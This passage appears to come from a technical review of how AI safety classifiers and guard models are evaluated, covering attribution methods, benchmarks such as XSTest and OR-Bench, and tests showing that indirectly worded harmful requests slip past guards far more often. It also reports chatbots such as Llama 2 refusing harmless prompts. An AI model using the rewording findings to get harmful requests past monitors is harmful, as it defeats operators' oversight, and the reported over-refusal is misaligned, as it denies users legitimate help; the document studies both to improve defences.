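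Input reduction also can't be used to examine harmful texts that the classifier missed, because it can only start from a text that scores above the cut-off. The invented rule that flags every prompt with a listed word would do almost perfectly on OpenAI's check, since every flagged prompt would shrink to a listed word, but it would still miss 90% of harmful prompts.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency separately

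Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measured how necessary and how sufficient words are for the predictions of hate speech classifiers. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a good classifier's prediction, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

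For a word *a* at position *i*, a verdict *y* and the opposite verdict *y′*, they define

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

Here *c* is a text similar to the original, and the arrow means that the experimenter puts a different word in position *i*. Necessity, *N*, is the chance that replacing the word reverses the verdict. Sufficiency, *S*, is the chance that inserting the word into a text with the opposite verdict produces the original verdict.

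Balkır and colleagues estimated these quantities by replacing words instead of deleting them, which avoids most of the broken fragments that input reduction creates. They generated about 100 replacements for each word with a language model fine-tuned on harmless comments. The harmless training data matters for sufficiency, because a model trained on all comments might fill the gaps around "Muslims" with abuse, which the classifier would correctly flag.

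They trained six classifiers on three datasets, which are named here after their first authors. Each classifier was trained on either a label for hate speech or a broader label for abuse. They then estimated the sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences. They also counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims".

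| Training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
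| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

High sufficiency in hateful sentences was correlated with false alarms on harmless ones. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained language model, BERT, so the differences between rows come mainly from the data and labels.

Necessity predicted a different error, which was flagging sentences that insulted objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse label, where the group names were least necessary, flagged 37% of these sentences, while the one trained on Vidgen's hate label, where they were most necessary, flagged none. The test covers only two groups and short, templated sentences, but it links an internal measurement to errors that a user would notice.

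### Attributing a score to words

Word attribution gives each word a single number for its contribution to the score. One common method, Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), is based on game theory. A word's Shapley value is how much the score changes, on average, when that word is added, over all possible orders of adding the text's words one by one. Ten words have 3,628,800 orders, so in practice SHAP estimates the average from a sample.

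A single number per word cannot show whether the word is necessary or sufficient for a flag. In the first invented classifier, where either word is enough, the first word added raises the score by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. In the second classifier, where both words are needed, the score rises by 0.8 only when the second word is added. Averaged over both orders, each word gets 0.4 in either classifier, but only the first classifier would flag a harmless text containing just one of the words.

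Balkır and colleagues compared classifiers trained on Founta's and Davidson's abuse labels. The word "Muslims" had nearly the same SHAP value in both (0.39 and 0.37), but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) used attribution to study a toxicity classifier's mistakes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 20,000 news-site comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 94% accurate, but 92% of the test comments were not toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored almost as well. The fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 non-toxic ones.

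Two of the classifier's recurring failures are lexical over-attribution and indirect toxicity. In lexical over-attribution, the classifier flags a harmless comment because of one isolated trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. SHAP attributed most of the score for these comments to a single cue. Indirect toxicity is abuse expressed through rhetoric or implication, which the classifier tends to miss. The SHAP attributions for the missed comments were weak and spread out.

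The pattern in the false alarms is informative because many different words could have produced the same score. The weak attributions in the misses are less informative, because Shapley values add up to the difference between the text's score and a baseline score. When a text scores near the baseline, there is little difference to divide among its words, whatever the reason for the miss. Dhara and Sheth also based these patterns on representative examples, selected to avoid borderline predictions, so "recurring" doesn't tell us how often the patterns occur. One classifier trained for a single pass through a small sample may not be typical either.

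Dhara and Sheth also applied integrated gradients, which moves step by step from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word at each step. For the same classifier, it spread the credit more widely than SHAP did. In one comment that the classifier correctly passed, the three highest attributions went to "away", "war" and "to", which hardly explains the decision. Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as sensitivity to context, but it could also be partly a property of the method. They didn't measure which method more closely reflects what the classifier does.

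### What individual components respond to

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested how much toxicity classifiers depend on individual attention heads, small units that pass information between words. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, on Jigsaw's comments and, separately, on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that contains much subtler hostility. They then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the classifier became.

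Removing the most important attention head from the RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw's data cut its accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set that was half toxic. In BERT, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. In the two classifiers trained on ToxiGen, it fell by only about half a point, so they relied on many heads.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga removed two of the important heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test set to see what the heads responded to. For RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's data, removing the heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures are consistent with accuracy falling by about 41 points on toxic comments and rising by about 3 points on the others. The heads therefore seem to provide evidence that a comment is toxic, and the classifier has little else to rely on without them.

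Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that toxicity detection is concentrated in fewer heads in the Jigsaw models because toxicity is easier to predict from words in that data. The word statistics of the Wikipedia comments fit this explanation, but removing a head does not show which words activate it, so a head that detects toxicity may not be detecting keywords. The comparison does show that training the same pretrained model on different examples can produce a classifier that is organised differently.

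### Revealing a prompt piece by piece

These experiments concern toxicity classifiers, most of them small. In *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues examined newer guard models by revealing each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recording the score after each step. The prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words. Scores from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low to near certainty when an alarming fragment appeared. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict.

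Lek and colleagues used the test to promote their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, whose scores rose more smoothly. Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how well each label explains the words of the prompt, and computes

$$s = \log P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{safe})$$

This has the same form as a word's weight, but it applies to the whole prompt. During training, the guard has to account for all of the prompt's words, not just the most indicative ones.

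The researchers expected a good guard's score to rise gradually, but the evidence in a prompt can appear all at once. In "Could you please explain how to shoplift?", only the last word reveals the aim, so a perfect classifier's score would jump there. In "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn?", some rise after the first four words would also be understandable. Whether the score falls again at "weeds" is more informative. An abrupt jump shows that a fragment strongly affected the score at that point, but not that the final verdict was wrong.

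On complete XSTest prompts, the guards with abrupt jumps did better than the smooth one, LLaDA-Guard. WildGuard had an F1 of 94.6 and the largest Qwen3Guard 90.8, compared with 88.8 for LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard did best on another set, which contains only harmless prompts with unsafe-looking wording. It passed 88% of them, compared with 80% for Qwen3Guard and 77% for WildGuard. When Lek and colleagues made LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, using the same weights, its F1 on XSTest fell by only 0.2 points. The jumps are good evidence that short fragments can greatly change these guards' output, but they are a poor guide to how often the guards' final verdicts are wrong.

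### Information that a model has but may not use

Guard models may overreact to fragments, but *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, June 2026) makes it less likely that this is because the language models they are built on cannot tell an alarming word from a harmful request. The researchers studied eight general language models, none of them a guard. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers kept only whether each number was positive or negative. They recorded the typical pattern of signs for a few words about weapons and violence, then scored prompts by how closely the signs at the last token matched it, without training anything on labelled prompts.

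They report the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC requires no threshold, it is convenient for comparing scores but doesn't give the error rates an operator would see.

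The hardest comparison used hard negatives, which are harmless prompts with charged wording, such as a request to "kill a runaway process". Across the three depths measured in the first fifth of the layers, seven of the eight models had a best AUC between 0.86 and 0.95, and the other had a best of 0.79. At a single depth, 19% of the way through the layers, AUC for those seven models ranged from 0.84 to 0.94.

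Each group contained only ten prompts, so an AUC of 0.86 means that the harmful prompt scored higher in the equivalent of 86 of the 100 pairs. An AUC of 0.90 from so few prompts has an error of about 0.07, by a standard approximation. With ten harmless prompts, the lowest measurable false positive rate above zero is 10%, far above the 0.1% at which Hu and colleagues test classifiers. The comparison also concerns harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so it doesn't establish that the activations would reveal a harmful request in mild language, particularly since the reference pattern came from words about weapons and violence.

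Even if larger tests confirm the result, a guard built on one of these models might not use the information, because fine-tuning reinforces any rule that fits the labels. The guard's activations may still distinguish the two meanings of "kill" while its verdict depends mostly on the word itself.

Nalagatla and colleagues found a related separation inside the general models. The activation dimensions that best revealed a concept were largely not the ones that could make the model write about it. Across four models, the rank correlation between how well a dimension revealed a concept and how much it influenced the model's writing was only 0.01 to 0.11. Reversing the signs of the revealing dimensions still suppressed words related to the concept.

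Labels can also determine which information a classifier uses. In a separate test, the researchers used labelled examples from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity benchmark, to learn a weight for the sign of each activation. This simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 across the eight models. In Mistral 7B, the dimensions with the highest weights corresponded to profanity, yet the same model's activations had separated harmful prompts from harmless prompts with charged wording at an AUC of 0.94. Determining whether a deployed guard relies on profanity or harmfulness requires an intervention, such as steering the model's representation of explicitness and checking whether the verdict changes.

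## Tests with harmless prompts that contain alarming words

Researchers who see only a classifier's verdicts, and so cannot adjust its internal representations, can change a prompt's meaning while keeping its most alarming word. The usual example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. "Kill" is the only suspicious word in the question, so a classifier that flags the question has probably reacted to that word.

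A fair test also needs harmful prompts with the same word, because a classifier that never flagged anything would correctly allow every question about Python. A rule that flagged every prompt containing "kill" would catch every question about killing a person, but it would also flag the harmless ones. To get both kinds of question right, a classifier has to take other words into account.

### Writing the test items

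*HateCheck* (2020) applied this design to hate speech classifiers. It uses a method from software testing, in which engineers check one function at a time with small sets of targeted cases. Of its 29 tests, 18 use hateful texts and 11 use harmless ones. Each harmless text differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Slurs and obscenities have separate tests, so a developer can see which kind of word causes an error.

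Some of the harmless texts quote hate speech to condemn it. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 173 of them, built from templates, one of which calls a hateful statement "deeply hurtful". They test whether a classifier can tell condemning hate speech from expressing it, a distinction missing from the labels for Jigsaw's first Wikipedia comments. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to other languages but dropped those on reclaimed slurs and on innocent words that look like slurs, because most of those languages had no direct equivalents.

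Paul Röttger, who led the work on HateCheck, then adapted its design to prompts. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types, with some help from online dictionaries and GPT-4. They then made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts, for instance by changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. Every prompt is a one-sentence question in English.

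Half of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts depend on an alarming word. They use it in another sense, in a figure of speech, about a harmless target such as weeds, in a harmless setting such as a video game, or in a request for a definition. The other 125 resemble harmful prompts more in subject than in wording. They concern discrimination, historical events and private information, and one asks for James Bond's social security number. An overall error rate on XSTest therefore combines errors caused by words with errors caused by topics.

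OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger and contains commands as well as questions. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) count 81,720 prompts in it. For their own tests, they took harmless prompts only from its hard subset.

### Refusals by chatbots

HateCheck tests classifiers, but XSTest and OR-Bench were designed to find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues read every answer and sorted it into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In one partial refusal, a chatbot that was asked about killing time at an airport declined to promote anything harmful, and then suggested ways to pass the time.

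Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, from 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), the model fully refused 14%. When the researchers added safety instructions to a Mistral model, its full refusals rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to models being overly sensitive to certain words. That fits many of Llama 2's answers, but a chatbot can also interpret the word correctly and still refuse. For example, asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it could not help with killing anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 prompts, and 13 of those concerned private details of fictional characters, so its refusals had more to do with privacy than with violent words.

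Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have used XSTest to evaluate Llama 3, Claude and o1, according to Bocconi University, Röttger's institution at the time. Those results also concern chatbots. An oversensitive prompt classifier would still block harmless prompts even if the chatbot behind it answered every XSTest question.

When researchers give the same prompts to a classifier, they count an error each time it flags a harmless one. They don't have to judge partial refusals, but the number of errors depends on the threshold set for flagging a prompt.

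### How guard models score

Tasawong and colleagues tested six guard models on XSTest, OR-Bench and four other benchmarks, and used the default threshold of 0.5 to decide whether a prompt was flagged. They had developed none of the six, so their figures are independent. The table shows how many prompts each guard flagged, calculated from the published recall and precision. It omits Aegis-Permissive, whose published XSTest figures are inconsistent with one another.

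| Guard model | XSTest: harmless prompts flagged, of 250 | XSTest: harmful prompts caught, of 200 | OR-Bench: harmless prompts flagged | OR-Bench: harmful prompts caught, of 683 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3 (1.2%) | 183 | about 1,020 | 678 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7 (2.8%) | 154 | about 210 | 559 |
| NemoGuard | 38 (15.2%) | 185 | about 750 | 643 |
| ShieldGemma | 49 (19.6%) | 173 | about 370 | 408 |
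| Aegis-Defensive | 76 (30.4%) | 178 | about 1,060 | 669 |

WildGuard raised the fewest false alarms on XSTest, but on OR-Bench it raised almost five times as many as Llama Guard 3. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, since WildGuard also caught far more of OR-Bench's harmful prompts. A higher threshold might not have reduced WildGuard's false alarms much, because Tasawong and colleagues found that it was extremely confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones. Lek and colleagues found a similar contrast between WildGuard's results on XSTest and on another set of harmless prompts.

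Two 2026 papers from the University of Arizona report XSTest results for newer guards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a small classifier that learns to give a verdict and mark the words behind it. The best version flagged 4 of the 250 harmless prompts (1.6%). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which is built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and learns to imitate ARBITER, an earlier guard from the same team. ARBITER writes out the case for a harmless reading and the case for a harmful one before choosing. LR-GUARD makes this comparison internally, without writing out the two cases.

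On XSTest, LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 4.00%, and missed 9 of the 200 harmful ones. ARBITER flagged 12 harmless prompts, two more than LR-GUARD. By a standard approximation, 10 errors in 250 prompts are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 2% to 7%.

These figures for LEG and LR-GUARD come from the guards' own developers. Neither paper compares its guard with WildGuard on XSTest, although WildGuard would have been among the strongest competitors. Tasawong and colleagues' independent test gave WildGuard an F1 of 94.8, compared with the developers' figures of 92.9 for the best version of LEG and 95.3 for LR-GUARD.

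A false positive rate on XSTest also doesn't predict how often a guard will wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts, because most harmless prompts contain no alarming words. If 2% of a service's harmless prompts contained such words and the guard wrongly flagged 4% of those, they would add only 0.08 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. A service for programmers, crime writers or nurses might receive a much larger share of such prompts.

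### When the test resembles the training data

Islam and Surdeanu trained the same LEG design on three datasets. They also trained plain classifiers to predict only the verdict. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model flagged.

| Training data | LEG, 86 million parameters | LEG, 304 million parameters | Plain classifier, 86 million | Plain classifier, 304 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
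| AEGIS2.0 | 40.0% | 22.0% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 11.2% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

Training data matters more than design. A plain classifier trained on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, made far fewer false alarms than either version of LEG trained on AEGIS2.0, a dataset from NVIDIA. The version of LR-GUARD with the 4.00% rate was also trained on WildGuardMix.

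WildGuardMix contains harmless prompts much like those in XSTest. Tasawong and colleagues reproduce a few, including "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" and a question about mastering a combination of moves in the fighting game Tekken. XSTest has types of prompt for figures of speech and for violence in games. It therefore tests a guard trained on WildGuardMix partly on kinds of prompt that were in the guard's training data.

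Developers may also have trained on XSTest's prompts, which Röttger and colleagues publish in a single file, but these results don't show that any did. Islam and Surdeanu measured how many words their training and test prompts share, but they published figures only for the three datasets in the table, not for XSTest.

Training a guard on prompts similar to those in XSTest is legitimate, because harmless prompts with alarming words make useful hard negatives. But XSTest alone can't show whether a guard trained this way has learned that "kill" has several meanings or only that questions about computer processes and video games are safe.

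The same LR-GUARD model's low rate of false alarms on XSTest didn't hold on every dataset. It flagged 4.00% of harmless prompts on XSTest, 5.34% on ToxicChat and 40.11% on AEGIS2.0. WildGuardMix's annotators might have called some of those AEGIS2.0 prompts harmful, so the model may not have misunderstood a word in every case. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 still flagged 16.46% of the harmless prompts in that dataset.

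Another experiment supports a more favourable interpretation of LEG's low false positive rate on XSTest after training on WildGuardMix, that the training taught it to use context. Islam and Surdeanu hid the one, two or three words that LEG had marked as most unsafe, then ran the classifier again. On AEGIS2.0's test prompts, hiding three words cut the larger LEG's F1 from 87.8 to 37.8 when it was trained on AEGIS2.0, and from 81.6 to 47.1 when it was trained on WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix version also lost the least on the other two test sets. It therefore seems to depend somewhat less on a few words. The remaining dependence is large, though hiding the key words of a harmful prompt can also make the prompt harmless.

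A guard can have a low false positive rate simply because it rarely flags anything. The smaller LEG trained on ToxicChat flagged 6.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but its F1 of 72.7 implies that it caught only 124 of the 200 harmful ones, even though most of those contain the same alarming words.

### Ordinary words as shortcuts

Tasawong and colleagues also looked for the words that guards had learned to associate with each label. They ranked the words in a guard's training data by local mutual information, which for a word *w* and a label *y* is

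$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more often the label occurs with the word than it does across all cases. Multiplying by *p(w, y)*, the share of cases that have both the word and the label, favours common words. A rare slur can therefore rank below an everyday word that is only slightly associated with the harmful label.

In WildGuard's training data, the five entries most strongly associated with safe prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with harmful prompts included "Write", "Generate", "Create" and "the". The harmless training prompts were often questions, and the harmful ones were often commands. Most of the study's "keywords" are therefore not explicitly toxic, so evidence that guards rely on them shows reliance on shortcuts in general rather than on toxic words in particular.

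WildGuard's excellent result on XSTest may be partly due to the form of the prompts. They are all questions, and a guard that has learned to associate questions with safety is more likely to pass the harmless ones. Words from the list associated with safety make up 33.0% of an average harmless prompt in WildGuard's training data, 29.4% in XSTest and only 14.6% in OR-Bench, where WildGuard raised many false alarms. The question form can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard caught 183 of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, which are questions too.

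To test the influence of words directly, Tasawong and colleagues gave WildGuard and NemoGuard strings of 1 to 100 words drawn at random from the 100 words most associated with harm. One string began "controversial target from against". Both guards generally flagged these strings more often as the number of words grew, and more often than strings of words drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary. Words associated with safety made the guards flag harmful prompts less often, and this effect was larger in NemoGuard.

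The strings show that words can raise a guard's score even when they don't form a sentence. But scores for meaningless strings can be misleading, as they were for Feng and colleagues' fragments.

A further experiment used the six benchmarks' real prompts. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and scored the result with WildGuard. They then subtracted part of that score from the original one:

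$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\,f(X_{\text{shuffled}})$$

In this formula, *λ* reflects the share of associated words in the prompt, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Applying the full correction for words associated with harm raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. F1 rose slightly, from 79.6 to 80.2.

The vocabulary therefore caused some of WildGuard's false alarms and also helped it catch harmful prompts. The loss of recall doesn't mean that all of those catches were lucky, because the correction removes legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. A shuffled request for a weapon, for example, still contains the word "weapon". *The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than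 guessing, after telltale words were removed. The probes ranked most of the altered harmful prompts below the harmless ones, which suggests that the removal introduced a misleading cue as well as taking away information.

### Hiding or adding profanity

Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench pairs each harmless prompt with a version that lacks the alarming word. If a guard flags a question about killing a process, the results therefore don't show whether it reacted to "kill" or flags many technical questions. Ye, Song and colleagues made this paired comparison for hate speech in *Profanity as a cue*, which appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of a Japanese conference that publishes papers without peer review.

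Ye and colleagues worked mainly with English texts from HateCheck. They sorted the texts by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, counting slurs as profanity. A complaint that the train is late again, with an obscenity before "train", is profane but not hateful. They then replaced the profane word with a blank placeholder, replaced it with a tag that marked it as profanity, or added a general obscenity to the end of a clean text. They tested Perspective API, Llama Guard 3 and four general language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which they asked to classify each text as hateful or not.

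When the placeholder hid the profanity in harmless texts, accuracy rose sharply, often to almost 100%. Only the profane word had changed, so it had caused most of the false alarms on these texts. Adding an obscenity to clean, harmless texts produced many new false alarms, and tended to affect larger general models more than smaller ones. On hateful texts, hiding the profanity reduced accuracy for every system, most of all for Perspective. Tagging the profanity caused much smaller drops, which suggests that the systems responded more to the presence of profanity than to the particular word.

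The results for harmless texts are easier to interpret than those for hateful ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a hateful sentence may lose its hateful meaning when a placeholder hides the slur. A system that then changes its classification may be right. An obscenity added after a friendly statement about a minority could also make the statement sound sarcastic. Perspective scores toxicity, not hate, so a flag on the complaint about the train may be correct by its own standard.

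Ye and colleagues also asked the general models to reason before answering, which lowered accuracy on harmless profane texts. Their instructions told the models to check for profanity first and then decide whether the text was hateful, so the wording may have drawn the models' attention to the profanity.

Llama Guard 3 was the most robust system in the English tests, and Ye and colleagues credit its safety training. Their results on REACT, a collection whose language codes suggest Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans, don't support that conclusion. The table shows average accuracy across five sets of texts when the instructions to the language models contained no examples.

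| System | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 13% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 97% | 83% |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless profane texts, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, flagged 8%. Perspective's 95% is less impressive given how little it flagged overall. It flagged 60% of the hateful texts with profanity and 13% of those without, and in the Afrikaans set it flagged only 5% of the hateful profane texts. A classifier's sensitivity or robustness to English obscenities does not necessarily carry over to another language.

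The English results appear only in charts, so the exact sizes of the changes are hard to recover. The table of rules for sorting the HateCheck texts places texts with slurs in the category for harmless texts without profanity. Its rows seem to have been printed in the wrong order, and anyone repeating the experiment would first have to work out the correct one.

### Harmful prompts without alarming words

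These tests all measure well whether a classifier can recognise a harmless use of an alarming word, but they provide much less information about harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues made their harmful prompts by slightly editing harmless ones, which usually leaves the alarming word in place, and they warn that the harmful prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety.

A classifier can therefore score perfectly on XSTest and still depend on alarming words to detect harm. It could pass every prompt that lacks a word such as "kill" and examine the context only when such a word appears. It would pass the question about the Python process and flag the one about a person.

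In the invented chatbot service, a classifier that used the same word list as the simple rule but always interpreted the words correctly would eliminate all 186 false alarms, raising precision from 27% to 100%. Its recall would stay at 10%, so it would still miss 90% of the prompts it should catch.

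## Tests that vary how plainly a harmful request is worded

A researcher can test whether a guard misses harmful prompts because of their wording by keeping the request fixed and changing only its explicitness, meaning how plainly it states the aim. HateCheck and XSTest do the reverse by keeping an alarming word and changing what the text means. A guard whose decisions depended only on what an answer would enable would flag every version of a request equally often, so if a guard flags the plainer versions more often, some of its decisions depend on the wording.

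### One request at three levels

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Sripad Karne of Columbia University tested guards on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request has an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it in neutral language, and a blunt version that states it in charged language. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used the same threshold for all three versions. The table shows the share of the 647 requests that each guard flagged.

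| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Most of the increase comes between the indirect and direct versions. For Llama Guard 3, it is 62 percentage points, compared with 17 between direct and blunt. A plain statement of the aim is therefore usually enough for the guards to flag a request, even without charged language. But stating a harmful aim plainly often means naming the harmful act, so toxic keywords become more common as requests become more explicit, and the test can't show how much of the effect comes from particular words.

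The guard that reads a written policy, gpt-oss-safeguard, was the least sensitive to wording, but its figures are also the least certain. Most of its scores were so close to 1 that Karne had to set the threshold within a hundred-millionth of 1, where numerical noise determines some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

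Guards can still rank indirect harmful requests above ordinary prompts fairly well. WildGuard gave an indirect request a higher score than an ordinary prompt 96% of the time, but it flagged only 54% of the indirect requests because the threshold must be high enough that few ordinary prompts cross it. Google's Gemma 4, the language model the guards were protecting, also refused far fewer indirect requests than plainly worded ones, so its misses overlapped with theirs.

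Lowering the threshold catches more indirect requests but also flags more ordinary prompts. In a test set of 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered, Qwen3Guard caught 24% with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, and 68% with it set to flag 10%. In the invented service with a million prompts, a false positive rate of 10% would produce almost 100,000 false alarms.

Ordinary benchmark scores would hide most of these differences. In their original wording, 335 of the 647 requests were blunt, 298 direct and only 14 indirect. If the flag rates in the table applied equally to original and reworded requests, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard would each catch about 93% of the originals and Llama Guard 3 about 84%. gpt-oss-safeguard, which did best on indirect requests, would catch the fewest, about 75%.

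Which guard an operator should prefer therefore depends on how users word harmful requests. Let *q* be the share of harmful prompts that are indirect, and suppose the rest are direct. Then

$$\text{recall} = q\,r_{\text{indirect}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{direct}}$$

where each *r* is the flag rate at that level. Llama Guard 3 would have a recall of 0.77 − 0.62*q*, and gpt-oss-safeguard 0.74 − 0.15*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 6%. If half of the harmful prompts were indirect, Llama Guard 3 would catch 46% of them all and gpt-oss-safeguard about 67%.

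### Do the versions ask for the same thing?

Two language models checked every set of versions, and two people checked 100 of the sets. The people judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%, but ranked all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% by chance. They mostly disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions. These checks therefore support the difference between indirect and direct wording better than the difference between direct and blunt wording.

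Two prompts can make the same request but differ in how ambiguous they are. Suppose nine in ten people who send a blunt version mean harm, but only one in ten who send the indirect version do. A classifier that estimated intent correctly would then give the indirect version a much lower score. Some of the fall in flag rates for indirect prompts may therefore be justified, particularly for requests with many innocent uses. Intent matters less if the answer would give any reader a dangerous capability.

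Karne's evidence suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain most of the misses. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a less explicit version. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful. The two human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers usable for the original request. The model had generally identified the request's purpose, though this doesn't show that everyone who might send the indirect version means harm. Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard to catch most of the indirect requests with few extra flags on ordinary prompts, so their wording must still have contained useful evidence.

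The remaining 14% may include requests that became milder when reworded, or answers that were useless. Some benchmark prompts are ambiguous even before rewording. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English prompts in a multilingual safety benchmark looked from their wording alone. It rated 45 as benign or open to a benign reading. One asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and letting it through is correct even if the benchmark counts that as a miss.

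The result also depends on the starting request. Karne's published recall figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged 21% of the indirect requests taken from AEGIS2.0, compared with 51% of those from HarmBench and 45% of those from StrongREJECT, the other two benchmarks. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also did worst on the requests from AEGIS2.0. Those requests may be milder or more ambiguous, or they may concern subjects that the guards handle badly.

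A language model wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions. Guards may react to the style of machine-written prompts, and real users may be indirect in other ways. Indirect wording lowered Qwen3Guard's flag rate even on 2,000 harmless prompts, from 1.4% to 0.6%, so some of the fall on harmful requests may be a general effect of style. Length is less likely to explain the fall. The indirect versions were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, but the guards flagged the blunt versions more often than the direct ones, even though the blunt ones were longer (32 tokens against 20).

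Karne dropped 67 of the set's original 714 requests, including 29 that the language model refused to reword. Most of those 29 were about biological hazards, so the flag rates may not apply to one of the areas operators worry about most. The requests are all single messages in English, so the test doesn't cover other languages or harmful aims that emerge over a conversation.

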